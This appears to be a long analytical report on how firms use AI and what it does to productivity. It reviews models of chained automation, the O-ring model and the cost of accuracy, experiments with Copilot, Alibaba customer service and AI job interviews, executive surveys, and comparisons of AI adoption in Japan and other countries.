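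The formula leaves out the cost of running the AI and assumes that the check catches every failure. Demirer and colleagues justify the omission by comparing the AI with a flat subscription, but firms that pay by the token would pay for every failed attempt. The assumption about checking is optimistic when a person sees only the final output of a chain of steps. For example, GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture of a bathroom whose 3D model was malformed.

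### What the tests of the model found

Demirer and colleagues tested whether people already use AI in the pattern their model predicts. They took about 18,000 tasks in 872 occupations from O*NET and treated each task as a step. They used human ratings from earlier research to identify which tasks AI could speed up, and Anthropic's records of Claude conversations to identify which tasks people actually used AI for. People used AI for about 13% of the tasks, and the researchers counted the rest as manual.

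O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so the researchers used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to arrange each occupation's tasks in a plausible sequence. They also used the American Productivity & Quality Center's Process Classification Framework, in which practitioners list the steps of business processes, in order where one exists. That gave them 13,482 steps in 525 groups of processes.

The model predicts that AI-executed steps will sit next to each other. In the O*NET data, unbroken runs of such steps averaged 1.45 steps, longer than in practically all of 1,000 random reorderings. In the practitioners' processes, they averaged 1.16 steps, compared with 1.09 in random orders. Both differences are too large for chance, but long chains are rare in these data, and an average of 1.16 means that most runs in the practitioners' processes are a single step.

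AI should also be more likely to do a step if it does the step before or after it. Among similar tasks that appear in different occupations, AI was about 11 percentage points more likely to do a task when it also did the one immediately before or after. The figure fell to 5 or 6 points in comparisons limited to related occupations. Whether AI did tasks two places away made no clear difference.

This is the most persuasive result, but some of it may have a simpler explanation. Consecutive tasks are often alike, so AI may be good at both. Comparing similar tasks across occupations only partly solves this problem, because "analysing data" is different work for an astronomer and a receptionist. When Demirer and colleagues looked only at tasks that people mostly delegate to AI outright, which is closer to their model's definition of automation, the effects were smaller and often statistically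 insignificant.

The remaining prediction is that firms will use AI less where the suitable steps are scattered. Demirer and colleagues reported a clear effect of this kind in the O*NET data in an earlier version of the paper, but it is absent from the October 2026 version. The earlier result may have arisen because the regressions used a broad definition of AI-suitable tasks to measure scattering but a narrow one to control for the number of such tasks. In the new version, they do find the predicted effect in the practitioners' processes, but to carry over the AI labels they had to match the wording of each step to an O*NET task, and only 15% of the steps matched closely enough. The estimated effect has the same sign at every cut-off they use for a close match, but its size varies almost sixfold.

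Tests partly support the machine-generated orders. Demirer and colleagues had GPT-5-mini reorder 345 shuffled sequences from the practitioners' framework. It put 70% of neighbouring pairs in the right order, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and reproduced the whole sequence in 24% of cases. It did about as well on neighbouring pairs in event logs covering more than 215,000 real cases, from traffic fines to hospital treatment for sepsis. Reversing about three pairs in ten still matters, because the predictions are about neighbouring steps.

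A bigger problem is that the Claude records combine many people's conversations. If one accountant used Claude to enter figures and another used it to write the report, the two neighbouring tasks count as a chain, even though nobody ran them together. The tests give modest support to the idea that AI use clusters in neighbouring steps, but they don't measure time or cost, so they can't show that chains save anyone 7 minutes.

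### Putting the freed time into the other steps

The bottleneck calculation counts claims per hour, so time spent handling each claim better counts as wasted. Gans and Goldfarb think this leaves out one of the main benefits of partial automation. Their argument builds on the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, the failure of any step ruins the product. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social-science research, quotes the economist David Autor as saying that making one step more reliable therefore raises the value of improving all the others.

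*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) writes a firm's output in Kremer's model as the product of its workers' outputs, so an improvement by one worker adds more to the firm's output when the others are good. Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) multiplies the qualities of tasks in the same way. In this model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among her tasks, so when a machine takes one over, she has more time for each of the rest and does them better.

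Suppose the adjuster spends 20 minutes on each of three steps and gets each right 90% of the time. She gets the whole claim right 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. AI then takes over one step and also gets it right 90% of the time. She now has 30 minutes for each of the other two steps and gets each right 95% of the time. The share of claims with no errors rises to 0.9 × 0.95², or 81%. She settles no more claims than before, so measured productivity doesn't change, but about 30% fewer claims go wrong.

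The AI doesn't even need to match her. As long as it gets its step right at least 81% of the time, the claim as a whole is no worse than before. Automating more may not help, though. If AI took a second step and she spent all 60 minutes on the last one, reaching 97%, the claim would be right only 79% of the time. With AI at this level, one automated step is better than none, two or three. (The success rates are invented; how much better people do with more time varies from job to job.)

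Gans and Goldfarb conclude that judging automation one task at a time is misleading, because automating one task changes what a firm gains from automating another. They also conclude that firms may have to automate several tasks together or none, even if AI improves smoothly, and that workers' income can rise under partial automation because the tasks they keep become more valuable. In that case, measures that count how many of a job's tasks AI could do would overstate how many workers it will displace.

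They agree with Demirer and colleagues that automation tends to take over several steps at once, but for a different reason. In Demirer and colleagues' model, AI spares the worker a check between neighbouring steps, while in theirs it frees time that she can spend on the remaining steps, wherever they are in the process. Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022), in *The Remainder Effect*, use a standard model of automation to reach the related result that displacing labour from some tasks raises the returns to skill on the tasks that remain.

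Whether the insurer gains depends on how it uses the time the tool saves. If it gives the adjuster a third more claims, she has no extra time for each one. If extra time wouldn't make her more accurate, she may as well take the additional claims. The argument for giving her more time per claim is strongest for work that benefits from care, such as deciding whether a policy covers a disputed leak. It is weak for tasks that extra thought doesn't improve, such as typing in an invoice number.

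Multiplying the quality of each step also lowers the estimated reliability of long stretches of unsupervised work. If AI does all eight steps of a claim and gets each right 95% of the time, it gets the whole claim right only 66% of the time. To get 90% of claims right, it would need almost 99% accuracy on each step.

### When the last few per cent cost too much

Li and colleagues argue for partial automation on the grounds that each improvement in an AI system's accuracy costs more than the one before. Accuracy rises with more training data, longer training and larger models, but reaching 99% may cost far more than reaching 95%, and the labour saved doesn't grow to match. At some point another dollar spent on accuracy saves less than a dollar of wages, and the firm should stop there and leave the remaining work to people.

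Their cost formula adds the wages of the people still needed to the cost of the AI. Suppose an insurer spends $100,000 a year on checking photographs of damage, and could pay for systems that do different shares of the work. The figures below are invented, in thousands of dollars a year:

| Share of work AI does | Cost of AI | Total cost, one insurer | Total cost, 10 insurers sharing the AI | Total cost, 100 insurers sharing it |
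|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 60% | 10 | 50 | 410 | 4,010 |
| 80% | 20 | **40** | 220 | 2,020 |
| 95% | 60 | 65 | **110** | 560 |
| 100% | 200 | 200 | 200 | **200** |

The single insurer does best if AI does 80% of the work. Full automation is technically possible but would cost it twice as much as using no AI. Ten insurers sharing one system should automate 95% of the work, and a hundred sharing one should automate all of it. A small insurer that spends only $15,000 a year on the work shouldn't automate any of it, because even the cheapest system would cost more than it saves.

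Li and colleagues estimated these curves empirically for computer vision, AI that interprets images. They trained an image model under 80 combinations of data, size and difficulty to measure how accuracy changes with spending. They also surveyed 3,778 people familiar with the relevant occupations about how often workers make mistakes, and used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to break 420 visual tasks into smaller decisions. A truck driver's vehicle inspection became about 20 yes-or-no questions, while a zoologist identifying an animal might face one question with 500 possible answers.

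One study found that individual firms could profitably automate visual tasks that account for about 11% of the pay for all such tasks, mostly through partial automation. The share is much higher when one system serves every firm with the same task. The study concludes that partial automation is often the cheapest option, both during a transition and in the long run.

The 11% figure is a poor guide to generative AI today. It covers one kind of AI, relies on a survey from late 2023, and describes firms that pay to train their own specialised models. Many firms now rent a general model that thousands of others also use, which is closer to the right-hand columns of the table. Li and colleagues also assume that a person's working time falls in proportion to the uncertainty AI removes. They base this on experiments that timed people making choices and reading, but an adjuster may reread the whole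 file however little uncertainty the software leaves.

The long-run claim holds only if AI prices stay high enough relative to wages. In the table, cutting the price of AI to a tenth moves the single insurer's best choice from 80% to 95%, just as sharing the cost among ten insurers does. Cutting the price to a hundredth makes full automation cheapest. The price of a given level of AI performance is falling quickly, so the best arrangement this year may not be the best in three years. Partial automation would last longest where the remaining cost isn't computing, as with rare cases that have hardly any training data.

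In Li and colleagues' results, a firm that adopts AI for a task typically automates the large majority of it and leaves the rest to people. This partial automation goes much further than an adjuster occasionally pasting a quote into a chatbot, so the results don't justify shallow use in itself.

### When to stop at shallow use

Whether a firm should keep a person checking every case depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose an insurance adjuster's time costs $60 an hour, so a 10-minute check costs $10, and the software is wrong in 2% of cases. If an uncaught mistake on a claim for a cracked phone screen costs $100, the check prevents an average loss of only $2 a claim. If a mistake on a house fire claim costs $20,000, the check prevents an average loss of $400. The insurer should therefore automate phone claims end to end and review only a sample, but keep an adjuster checking every house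 fire claim, even though it uses the same software for both.

Shallow use is also the best choice when a process handles too few cases to repay the cost of building a system to automate it, when a person can't check the final output without redoing the steps behind it, or when the time saved helps people do the remaining steps better. In these cases, a low reported level of automation doesn't mean the firm is losing anything.

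Automating part of a process fails when the saved minutes are lost or only lengthen the queue at the next step. A firm also goes wrong when it tests AI on single steps, finds that none saves time, and never tries automating the whole sequence. The insurer with three 15-minute steps would make that mistake at a success rate of 0.64, and the mistake would waste more time as models improve. At a success rate of 0.90, a three-step chain takes 13.7 minutes, while three separately checked AI steps take 33.

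If an insurer says in a survey that AI only supplements its employees' work, it may have good reason to keep a person checking house-fire claims, or it may never have tried having AI do several steps in a row. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how long each step and each check takes, how often the AI completes a series of steps correctly, and how much an uncaught mistake costs.

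## What has happened to productivity in firms and experiments

Few firms closely time each step of their work, and fewer publish the results, so researchers measure AI's effect on productivity in other ways. They give AI to some workers or firms and not to others, track the pay of people who use it, or ask executives how it has affected their business. The tools studied range from an email assistant to software that conducts job interviews.

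### An assistant for each worker

In early laboratory experiments with generative AI, participants had a single task that suited the tool, and researchers told them to use it. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied what people do with such a tool in their ordinary jobs. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms recruited 7,137 office workers and gave a randomly chosen half access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams. The other half went without it for six months, while Microsoft's software logged how both groups spent their time but not what they wrote.

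Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours, though the median worker opened it in only 39% of the weeks. Among those who used it in at least half the weeks because they had been given access, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours a week, or 31%. They still replied to about as many email threads as before.

Time in meetings didn't change, even though people used Copilot most in Teams. The number of documents they completed didn't change either, although they finished documents written with colleagues about 25% sooner. Dillon and colleagues think the results differ because workers can change how they handle email on their own but can't shorten a meeting unless everyone agrees.

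Coordination is a plausible obstacle, but the experiment tests this only weakly. If it were the obstacle, workers whose close colleagues also had Copilot should have changed more, and Dillon and colleagues found no significant difference. But firms could buy only 300 licences each, so even in the better-supplied half of the sample, an average of just 37% of close colleagues had one. The firm itself seemed to matter. Average use ranged from 6% of weeks in one firm to 75% in another, and a worker's firm predicted her use of Copilot much better than her previous work habits did.

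If workers had a 40-hour week and spent the saved time on equally productive work, access to Copilot would raise output per hour by about 3%, and regular use would raise it by about 10%. The experiment didn't measure output, so it can't confirm either figure. The email saving may also partly reflect how the software counts time. It ends an email session only after a 15-minute gap, so someone who used to glance at her inbox every ten minutes and then stopped may appear to save a lot of time. Microsoft sells Copilot, and three of the four researchers work for it.

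### Pay and hours in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, looked for effects on pay and hours instead. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that seemed especially open to chatbots, including accountants, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to monthly government records of earnings and hours up to December 2024, two years after the launch of ChatGPT. Using difference-in-differences, they compared the change in users' earnings since the launch with the change in non-users' earnings.

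The study found that chatbot use had no effect on earnings or recorded hours, with enough precision to rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Workers who used chatbots daily or reported saving more than an hour a day had no detectable gain either. Among users, 98% said that chatbots had not affected their earnings, according to *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary by RFBerlin, the institute that published the study. Employment and total wages changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

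Productivity may still have risen. The firms' financial data ended in 2022, so Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't see whether output grew. If an accountancy firm got 5% more work out of the same staff for the same pay, its owners would be better off, but the gain wouldn't appear in these records. The results are evidence against the claim that firms that embraced chatbots were already doing the same work with noticeably fewer people.

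Chatbot users changed occupation more often than non-users. The earnings of users who changed grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. But people often change occupation because the new job pays more, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the extra growth came from AI.

The technology covered by the Copilot experiment and the Danish records is now out of date. Both describe chatbots and assistants from 2023 and 2024, used mostly by individuals, before agents that could carry out long tasks were common. They are still useful as evidence of how people behave, especially what workers do with the time they save.

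### Where the saved time goes

Among the Danish chatbot users, 85% said they spent at least some of the saved time on other job tasks. About 30% spent more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. The last figure is probably too low, since some users won't admit this to a government statistics office.

The Copilot logs, which don't rely on self-reports, show that nearly a quarter of the email time regular users saved, about 50 minutes a week, came from outside their normal working hours. Their true output per hour may have risen, but payroll records that never counted evening email wouldn't show it. Regular users also had about four more hours a week in long stretches without email, but the logs don't record what they did in that time.

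Some of the time goes into work that AI creates. In Danish workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, 8% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with about 17% where employers promoted their use. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved reviewing AI output or making sure that the use of AI complied with rules. Another 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace, for example by writing a policy on its use.

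The extra checking can also fall on people who save no time. One in ten Danish teachers who had never used a chatbot said chatbots had given them new work, mostly because their pupils used them. If a pupil saves an hour on an essay and such a teacher spends ten minutes working out who wrote it, those ten minutes won't be included in a survey of users, although the hour will. The same can happen inside a firm when one department drafts with AI and another has to find the mistakes.

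### AI that runs the whole conversation

When AI handles a case itself, the saving no longer depends on each worker's habits. In August 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba tested a system that conducted entire customer-service chats on its shopping site, Taobao. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of the workers to supervise the system while still handling other chats themselves. The remaining 345 handled all their chats without it.

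Chats became 3.2% shorter on average, with no significant change in customers' ratings or in how often they came back with the same problem. The effect was small largely because the system could attempt only standard problems, which made up 5.8% of chats. Of the chats it attempted, it finished 35% without human help, so only about 2% of a supervising worker's chats were automated from start to finish.

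Wang and colleagues matched each chat that the system attempted with a similar one handled entirely by a person:

| How the AI's chat went | Share of AI's chats | Change in length | Change in rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished it alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 |
| Software called in a worker because the problem was too hard | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change |
| The worker stepped in on her own initiative | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 |
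| Software called in a worker because the customer was upset | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 |

Every kind of hand-over made the chat longer than if a person had handled it from the start. The AI system lost time on 65% of its chats and made up for it on the other 35%. When the AI called for help only after a customer had become upset, workers also seemed to try less hard, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. Human backup is therefore less of a safeguard when it arrives late. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main experiment, because chats on which the AI fails may be harder in ways that matching can't capture.

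The most surprising gain came in the chats that the AI had no part in. They became 1.8% shorter, and customers rated them slightly higher, by 0.09 points. Because they made up 94% of all chats, they seem to account for more than half of the overall saving. Workers who had fewer chats to handle at once switched away from difficult ones less often. Gans and Goldfarb's model predicts this benefit, because automating one task gives a worker more time for the rest. Customers gave lower ratings to the chats the AI handled, so a firm that judged the system only by those chats would miss the improvement in the others.

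A 3.2% shorter chat doesn't mean 3.2% more chats per hour, because workers handled about three chats at once and actively worked on each for only around half its duration. The shorter chats didn't lower what Alibaba paid per chat either, because supervisors received the same amount for an eligible chat whether or not the AI handled it.

### Faster interviews, slower decisions

A newer experiment automated a full step in recruitment, the job interview. Between March and June 2025, PSG Global Solutions, which recruits staff for other companies, used an AI voice agent to interview applicants for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, the AI, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters reviewed every interview and decided whether to offer the job.

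Of the applicants assigned to the AI interviewer, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a person, an increase of 12%. The firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. The number who started work rose by 18%, and the number who stayed at least a month rose by 17%, so the additional offers don't seem to have gone to unsuitable people. Jabarian and Henkel also report in their 2026 revision that the people hired from the AI group were no less productive. The AI covered more of the required topics, which probably gave recruiters more information. However, 7% of its interviews had technical problems, and another 5% ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to a machine.

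Hiring didn't get faster, though. Among people interviewed remotely who went on to start a job, those assigned to the AI waited an average of 0.6 days for their interview instead of 1.9. But the median time from interview to offer rose from 2.6 days to 6.7, and the whole process took 22 days instead of 19. Recruiters now had to assess people they had never spoken to, and the delay moved from the interview to the review. This is the same problem as at the insurer whose adjusters settle claims faster than the supervisor can approve them.

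Whether the AI saves money depends on local wages. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs $2.48 in the Philippines and an AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03, depending on the supplier's price. At the highest price, the AI costs more than a human interviewer there. In a high-wage country, where they estimate that a human interview costs $6.37, the AI is cheaper at any of these prices. These estimates are rough, and the AI figures exclude the time recruiters spend reviewing interviews.

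The experiment is large and well designed, but it covers only one recruiter and one kind of job in one country, as *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, points out. After the experiment ended, Jabarian took an unpaid position as the firm's chief AI economist.

### Teaching start-ups where to use AI

Alibaba and PSG decided where to use AI before the experiments began, but most firms have to work that out for themselves. *Mapping AI into Production*, a 2026 working paper by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, calls this the "mapping problem" and tests whether firms do better with help solving it.

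*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes an experiment with 515 start-ups in a training programme in autumn 2025. All of them got technical training, access to leading AI models and credits to pay for using them. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. Because both groups had the same tools, any difference between them should come from knowing where to use AI.

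The start-ups that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI than the other group, mainly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and had 1.9 times as much revenue. They also wanted 39.5% less outside investment, while their demand for labour didn't change.

These are by far the largest effects of any study here, and they come from the one experiment that pushed firms to rethink how they work. But a few firms may account for much of the revenue figure. The gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, and the top tenth of each group is only about 26 start-ups. One firm in the programme, which built a system to sort tenders, check them against the rules and price bids, went from no revenue to $40,000 in ten weeks. A few such successes can nearly double the average when most firms earn little or nothing.

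The preregistered plan also makes the revenue result less secure. The primary outcomes in *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025) are the number of AI uses that founders report, an index of progress and whether the firm survives for six months. The index records whether a firm earns any revenue, but the amount is only a secondary outcome. The workshops encouraged founders to put AI into their products as well as their operations, so some of the additional revenue may have come from customers' demand for AI products. Kim and colleagues planned to measure demand for labour through founders' hiring expectations rather than hours worked. Revenue per worker probably rose, but the published figures don't measure any gain in output per hour.

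An established insurer would find the same advice harder to follow than a start-up with three founders, who can quickly change how they work. The experiment shows that firms can miss valuable uses of AI tools they already have, which supports the organisational explanation of the gap. It doesn't show how much a bank would gain from the same advice, or how long that would take.

### What executives report

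Surveys of executives cover the established firms that the start-up experiment leaves out. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had not affected labour productivity over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average over the next three years, with output rising 0.8% and employment falling 0.7%. About half of the expected gain would therefore come from employing fewer people.

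Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 US financial executives over almost the same weeks and found gains. Asked directly, the executives estimated that AI raised labour productivity by an average of 1.8% in 2025. They also estimated how much AI had changed their firms' revenue and number of employees. Subtracting the change in employees from the change in revenue gives a productivity gain of only 0.6%.

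The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because an average can be positive even when most firms gain nothing. By the revenue measure, at least three-quarters of the US firms had no gain. If 20 firms in 100 gain 3% and the other 80 gain nothing, the average gain is 0.6%. If the remaining 11% of firms in the four-country survey had each gained 5%, the average would be almost the same, at 0.55%.

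They also asked about different things. Yotzov and colleagues defined productivity as sales per employee, while the US executives' 1.8% refers to output per worker, which the executives may have understood more broadly. If an insurer's adjusters write clearer letters and make fewer mistakes, an executive could truthfully say that they produce more, even if the insurer sells no more policies and has the same number of employees. This would help explain why the direct answers are three times as high as the revenue measure.

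Another reason, Baslandze and colleagues suggest, is that the revenue arrives late. In each sector, the productivity gain that executives reported for 2025 roughly equals the gain implied by the revenue and employment changes they expect in 2026. But the same executives gave both answers in the same questionnaire, and those who are enthusiastic about AI are likely to overestimate both. Actual revenue for 2026 will be a better test than the forecast.

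The expectations are harder to reconcile. The US financial executives expected a gain of 1.8% in 2026 alone by the revenue measure, while the US executives in the four-country survey expected 2.25% over three years. Part of the difference may come from how Baslandze and colleagues recorded the answers. Executives chose from ranges, and the researchers counted "1 to 5%" as 3% and "little to no change" as zero. A gain of 1% would therefore count as 3%, and a gain of 0.5% as zero. Using the lower or upper ends of the ranges doesn't remove the gap between direct answers and the revenue measure, but ranges this broad are a poor way to measure an effect of half a per cent.

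Baslandze and colleagues attribute only about 15% of the gain to additional capital per worker, and most of the rest to revenue-based total factor productivity. This split understates the cost of AI because more than half of firms' expected AI spending goes on subscriptions, services and training, which accountants treat as running costs rather than capital. If an insurer earns an additional $100,000 from software that costs $80,000 a year, the revenue-based measure counts the whole $100,000.

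The gains were larger in finance and highly skilled services, at about 0.8%, than in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services, at about 0.4%. They were most closely associated with firms that had invested in AI to improve their products or reach customers, and less so with firms that wanted to cut costs. The start-ups found most of their additional uses in similar areas. But both surveys' averages combine firms at every depth of use, from an owner who uses a chatbot to a company that has automated its processes, so they can't show whether the deeper users gained more.

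### Does depth cause the gains?

Firms that use AI more deeply report better results, both in the Census Bureau's regressions and among McKinsey's high performers, but such comparisons can be misleading. In Danish pay records from late 2024, chatbot users whose employers encouraged them earned about 9% more than otherwise similar workers who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to. That gap already existed before ChatGPT was released, so someone with only a survey from 2024 could have wrongly attributed all of it to AI.

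Firms may differ in the same way. Danish employers that encouraged chatbots tended to be more productive already. Size, age and other recorded characteristics explained little of the difference in employers' policies, but management quality is much harder to record. A company that knows who is responsible for each process will find it easier to redesign its work, and it would probably have done well without AI.

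Asking executives to separate out AI's effect doesn't solve this. Suppose an insurer raises prices, closes an office and buys an AI claims system, and its sales per employee rise 6% that year. To estimate AI's contribution, its finance chief has to imagine the same year without the system. Baslandze and colleagues show that the executives in their study forecast their own firms' sales well, but estimating AI's effect is a different skill. Executives can later compare a forecast with actual sales, but they have no year without AI to compare their estimate with.

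Random assignment deals with both problems, because chance doesn't favour well-managed firms and the comparison group shows what would have happened otherwise. Few studies have used it to test depth:

| Study | What chance decided | What the researchers measured | Depth tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dillon and colleagues | Which workers got Copilot | Time on email, meetings and documents | Individual use |
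| Wang and colleagues | Which workers supervised the AI | Length of chats, ratings, repeat contacts | Whole chats, for a small share of cases |
| Jabarian and Henkel | Who interviewed each applicant | Offers, job starts, retention, time to hire | One whole step |
| *Mapping AI into Production* | Which start-ups studied the cases | AI uses, tasks, customers, revenue | Reorganised work, in new firms |

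Only the start-up experiment used random assignment to study how firms organise their work. It randomised what founders were taught, and the founders then chose how to use it. None of the four studies measured output per hour across an established firm before and after the firm redesigned a process.

Many experiments deliberately avoid redesigning the workflow. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports randomised trials of seven uses of generative AI in online retail, the largest with up to 13 million subjects. The trials kept prices, other inputs and the rest of the workflow the same, so that any difference in sales would come from the AI. This is the right way to measure the value of adding AI to an existing process, but it excludes the larger changes that Hammer and Davenport thought mattered most.

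Experiments also tend to be short. Alibaba's lasted 17 days, and the company gave the system to all its workers the next day, which ended the comparison. If redesign costs money at first and pays off after two years, a 17-day trial would record only the cost. The Danish study followed people for two years but did not randomly assign them to use AI.

A large insurer could run a better test at little extra expense, since it can rarely change every office at once. If it had thirty claims offices, it could randomly choose ten to redesign the process around AI this year, ten to get the same AI tools without a redesign, and ten to wait. It would then count hours worked, claims settled and mistakes found in a sample of closed files for at least two years. Comparing the first two groups would show what redesign adds to the tools, and comparing the second with the third would show what the tools achieve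 alone. The offices that wait might lose some savings, but if the redesign went badly, as many did in the 1990s, the insurer would have limited the mistake to ten offices.

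## Japan compared with other countries

Experiments inside single firms can't show why AI seems to help companies more in some countries than in others, so international comparisons rely on surveys. Japan is a useful case because several of its surveys cover how firms use AI as well as whether they use it. However, its adoption rate is hard to establish. In early 2026, the communications ministry found that 86.4% of firms used generative AI for at least one kind of work. A Finance Ministry survey put AI use at 75%, while the research company Teikoku Databank put generative AI use at 34.5%.

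### Why Japan's adoption rates differ so much

Japan's 86.4% comes from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *企業等におけるAI利用の進展* (2026), the chapter on companies in the ministry's annual white paper. In the same survey, the rate was 98.1% in China, 91.6% in Germany and 90.9% in the United States. The ministry's *国内外における最新の情報通信技術の研究開発及びデジタル活用の動向に関する調査研究* (2026) describes the sample, which came from an online panel. Respondents had to be managers who understood their company's overall strategy, at firms with at least ten employees that had begun digitalising by 2025. The ministry received 515 replies in Japan and 309 in each of the other countries. More than two-thirds of the Japanese respondents worked for large companies, which in most industries meant at least 300 employees.

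Teikoku Databank's rate is based on answers from 10,312 businesses of all sizes in March 2026. According to Kyodo News' *Over 60% of Japanese firms with more than 1,000 workers use generative* (2026), 29.6% of firms with five or fewer employees used generative AI, compared with 63.6% of those with more than 1,000. Firm size explains much but not all of the difference between the two surveys, because even the rate for Teikoku's largest firms is 23 points below the ministry's average.

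The ministry's method raises its rate in other ways. It left out managers who didn't know their firm's policy on generative AI, who made up 7.4% of respondents in Japan but only 0.3% in each of the other countries. If none of these managers' firms used generative AI, the Japanese rate would be 80%. The ministry also let managers answer, for each of 14 kinds of work, that employees used generative AI to speed up their own tasks, so a firm whose staff use a chatbot only to tidy meeting minutes presumably counts as a user.

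Workers report much lower rates. FULLFACT's *12.9% of Workers Have AI at Workplace, 8.4% Use It Themselves* (2026) draws on a survey of 22,000 workers, of whom 6.4% used generative AI at work. FULLFACT sells help with AI, so it benefits from a wide gap, and the existing statistics it reanalysed date quickly. Workers may also not know about software that runs in another department. FULLFACT's *Japan's AI Utilization Stagnates at 'Have Used It'* (2026) reports that the share of individuals who had ever used generative AI rose from 9.1% in 2023 to 26.7% in 2024.

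The ministry's rates for other countries are even less believable as national averages. Eurostat found that 20% of EU enterprises used AI of any kind in 2025. National rates ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, so Germany's was at most 42%, but the ministry's survey put it at 91.6%. The Census Bureau put the American rate at 18% in December 2025, and the ministry's survey put it at 90.9% only weeks later.

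Comparing each country's own survey would be even less reliable. Japan ranks last of four countries in the ministry's survey, but Teikoku's 34.5% is well above the Census Bureau's 18% and Eurostat's 20%, which would make Japan a leader in AI adoption. The ministry at least asked everyone the same questions and recruited them in much the same way, so its differences between countries are more reliable than its adoption levels.

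### How deeply Japanese firms use AI

In a Reuters poll from the summer of 2026, 16% of Japanese companies had deployed AI company-wide as an integral tool, and about 60% used it in some parts of the business or in other limited ways. A further 18% hadn't decided whether to introduce it, and 6% weren't considering it. Allwork.Space's *Poll Finds Japan's AI Ambitions Outpace Corporate Adoption* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, reports that 219 of the 510 companies contacted replied. The 16% therefore represents about 35 companies.

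Company-wide deployment measures how widely a firm uses AI, but not how far it has automated its work. A manager at a wholesaler told the pollsters that the firm used AI company-wide, but only for "tasks such as document creation".

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has a better measure. For each kind of work, managers could say that employees used generative AI for their own tasks, that a department used it for particular tasks, or that the firm had changed the process to centre on AI. The last answer comes close to process redesign. The table gives the results for six of the 14 kinds of work, with the final column calculated from the other two:

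| Kind of work | Any use of generative AI | Process now centres on AI | Share of users whose process centres on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes and emails | 71.2% | 11.3% | 16% |
| Sales | 59.6% | 9.5% | 16% |
| Internal help desk | 50.9% | 11.9% | 23% |
| Customer support | 44.7% | 9.9% | 22% |
| Accounting and finance | 44.7% | 9.3% | 21% |
| Manufacturing | 42.4% | 6.0% | 14% |

Firms use AI most for meeting minutes and emails, but they are more likely to have rebuilt the process around it in help desks, customer support and accounting, where similar cases recur. With about 500 respondents, some of that difference could be chance. The survey question doesn't cover whether a person still checks the result, so some of these processes will be augmented rather than automated.

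The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a Japanese government body, also separates trial and individual use from use built into business processes. FULLFACT cites the IPA's survey to argue that personal use in Japan has outpaced integration into business processes.

PwC Japan's *生成AIに関する実態調査2026 春 6カ国比較* (2026), a six-country survey of generative AI, includes two interviews that illustrate how a company uses the technology. MS&AD, one of Japan's largest insurance groups, first used AI for drafting, summarising and searching. AI now also helps its staff answer enquiries, find similar past cases and conclude contracts, and a person makes the final check. Its managers think this check made staff more willing to accept the tools and eased worries about accuracy. They find it much harder to use AI on applications with attachments or images, or for work that combines data from several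 departments. The group plans to build AI into its core insurance work but has not yet done so.

An executive at Japan Tobacco says that adding AI to existing work is not necessarily a step toward rebuilding the work around AI. If he is right, a high rate of shallow use is weak evidence of how soon deeper use will follow. However, PwC chose both companies as examples, and it sells advice on this sort of change.

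### Six countries by breadth and by depth

PwC Japan surveyed 3,044 people online in February and March 2026: 932 in Japan, 670 in the US, 412 each in the UK and China, and 309 each in Germany and South Korea. All were at least section managers at large organisations, with annual sales of ¥50 billion or more (about $310 million), and all had some part in introducing generative AI.

PwC's most useful question on depth is how the respondent's department uses, or plans to use, generative AI in its processes. Respondents could say that it was formally part of the process, that employees used it at their own discretion, or that the department was still testing it. PwC's example of formal use is a rule that AI checks every newly drafted contract.

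| Country | Using AI or preparing a specific project | Already using AI | AI formally part of the department's processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 93% | 69% | 29% |
| China | 91% | 81% | 53% |
| US | 90% | 66% | 65% |
| UK | 89% | 65% | 58% |
| Germany | 88% | 51% | 42% |
| Japan | 87% | 71% | 30% |

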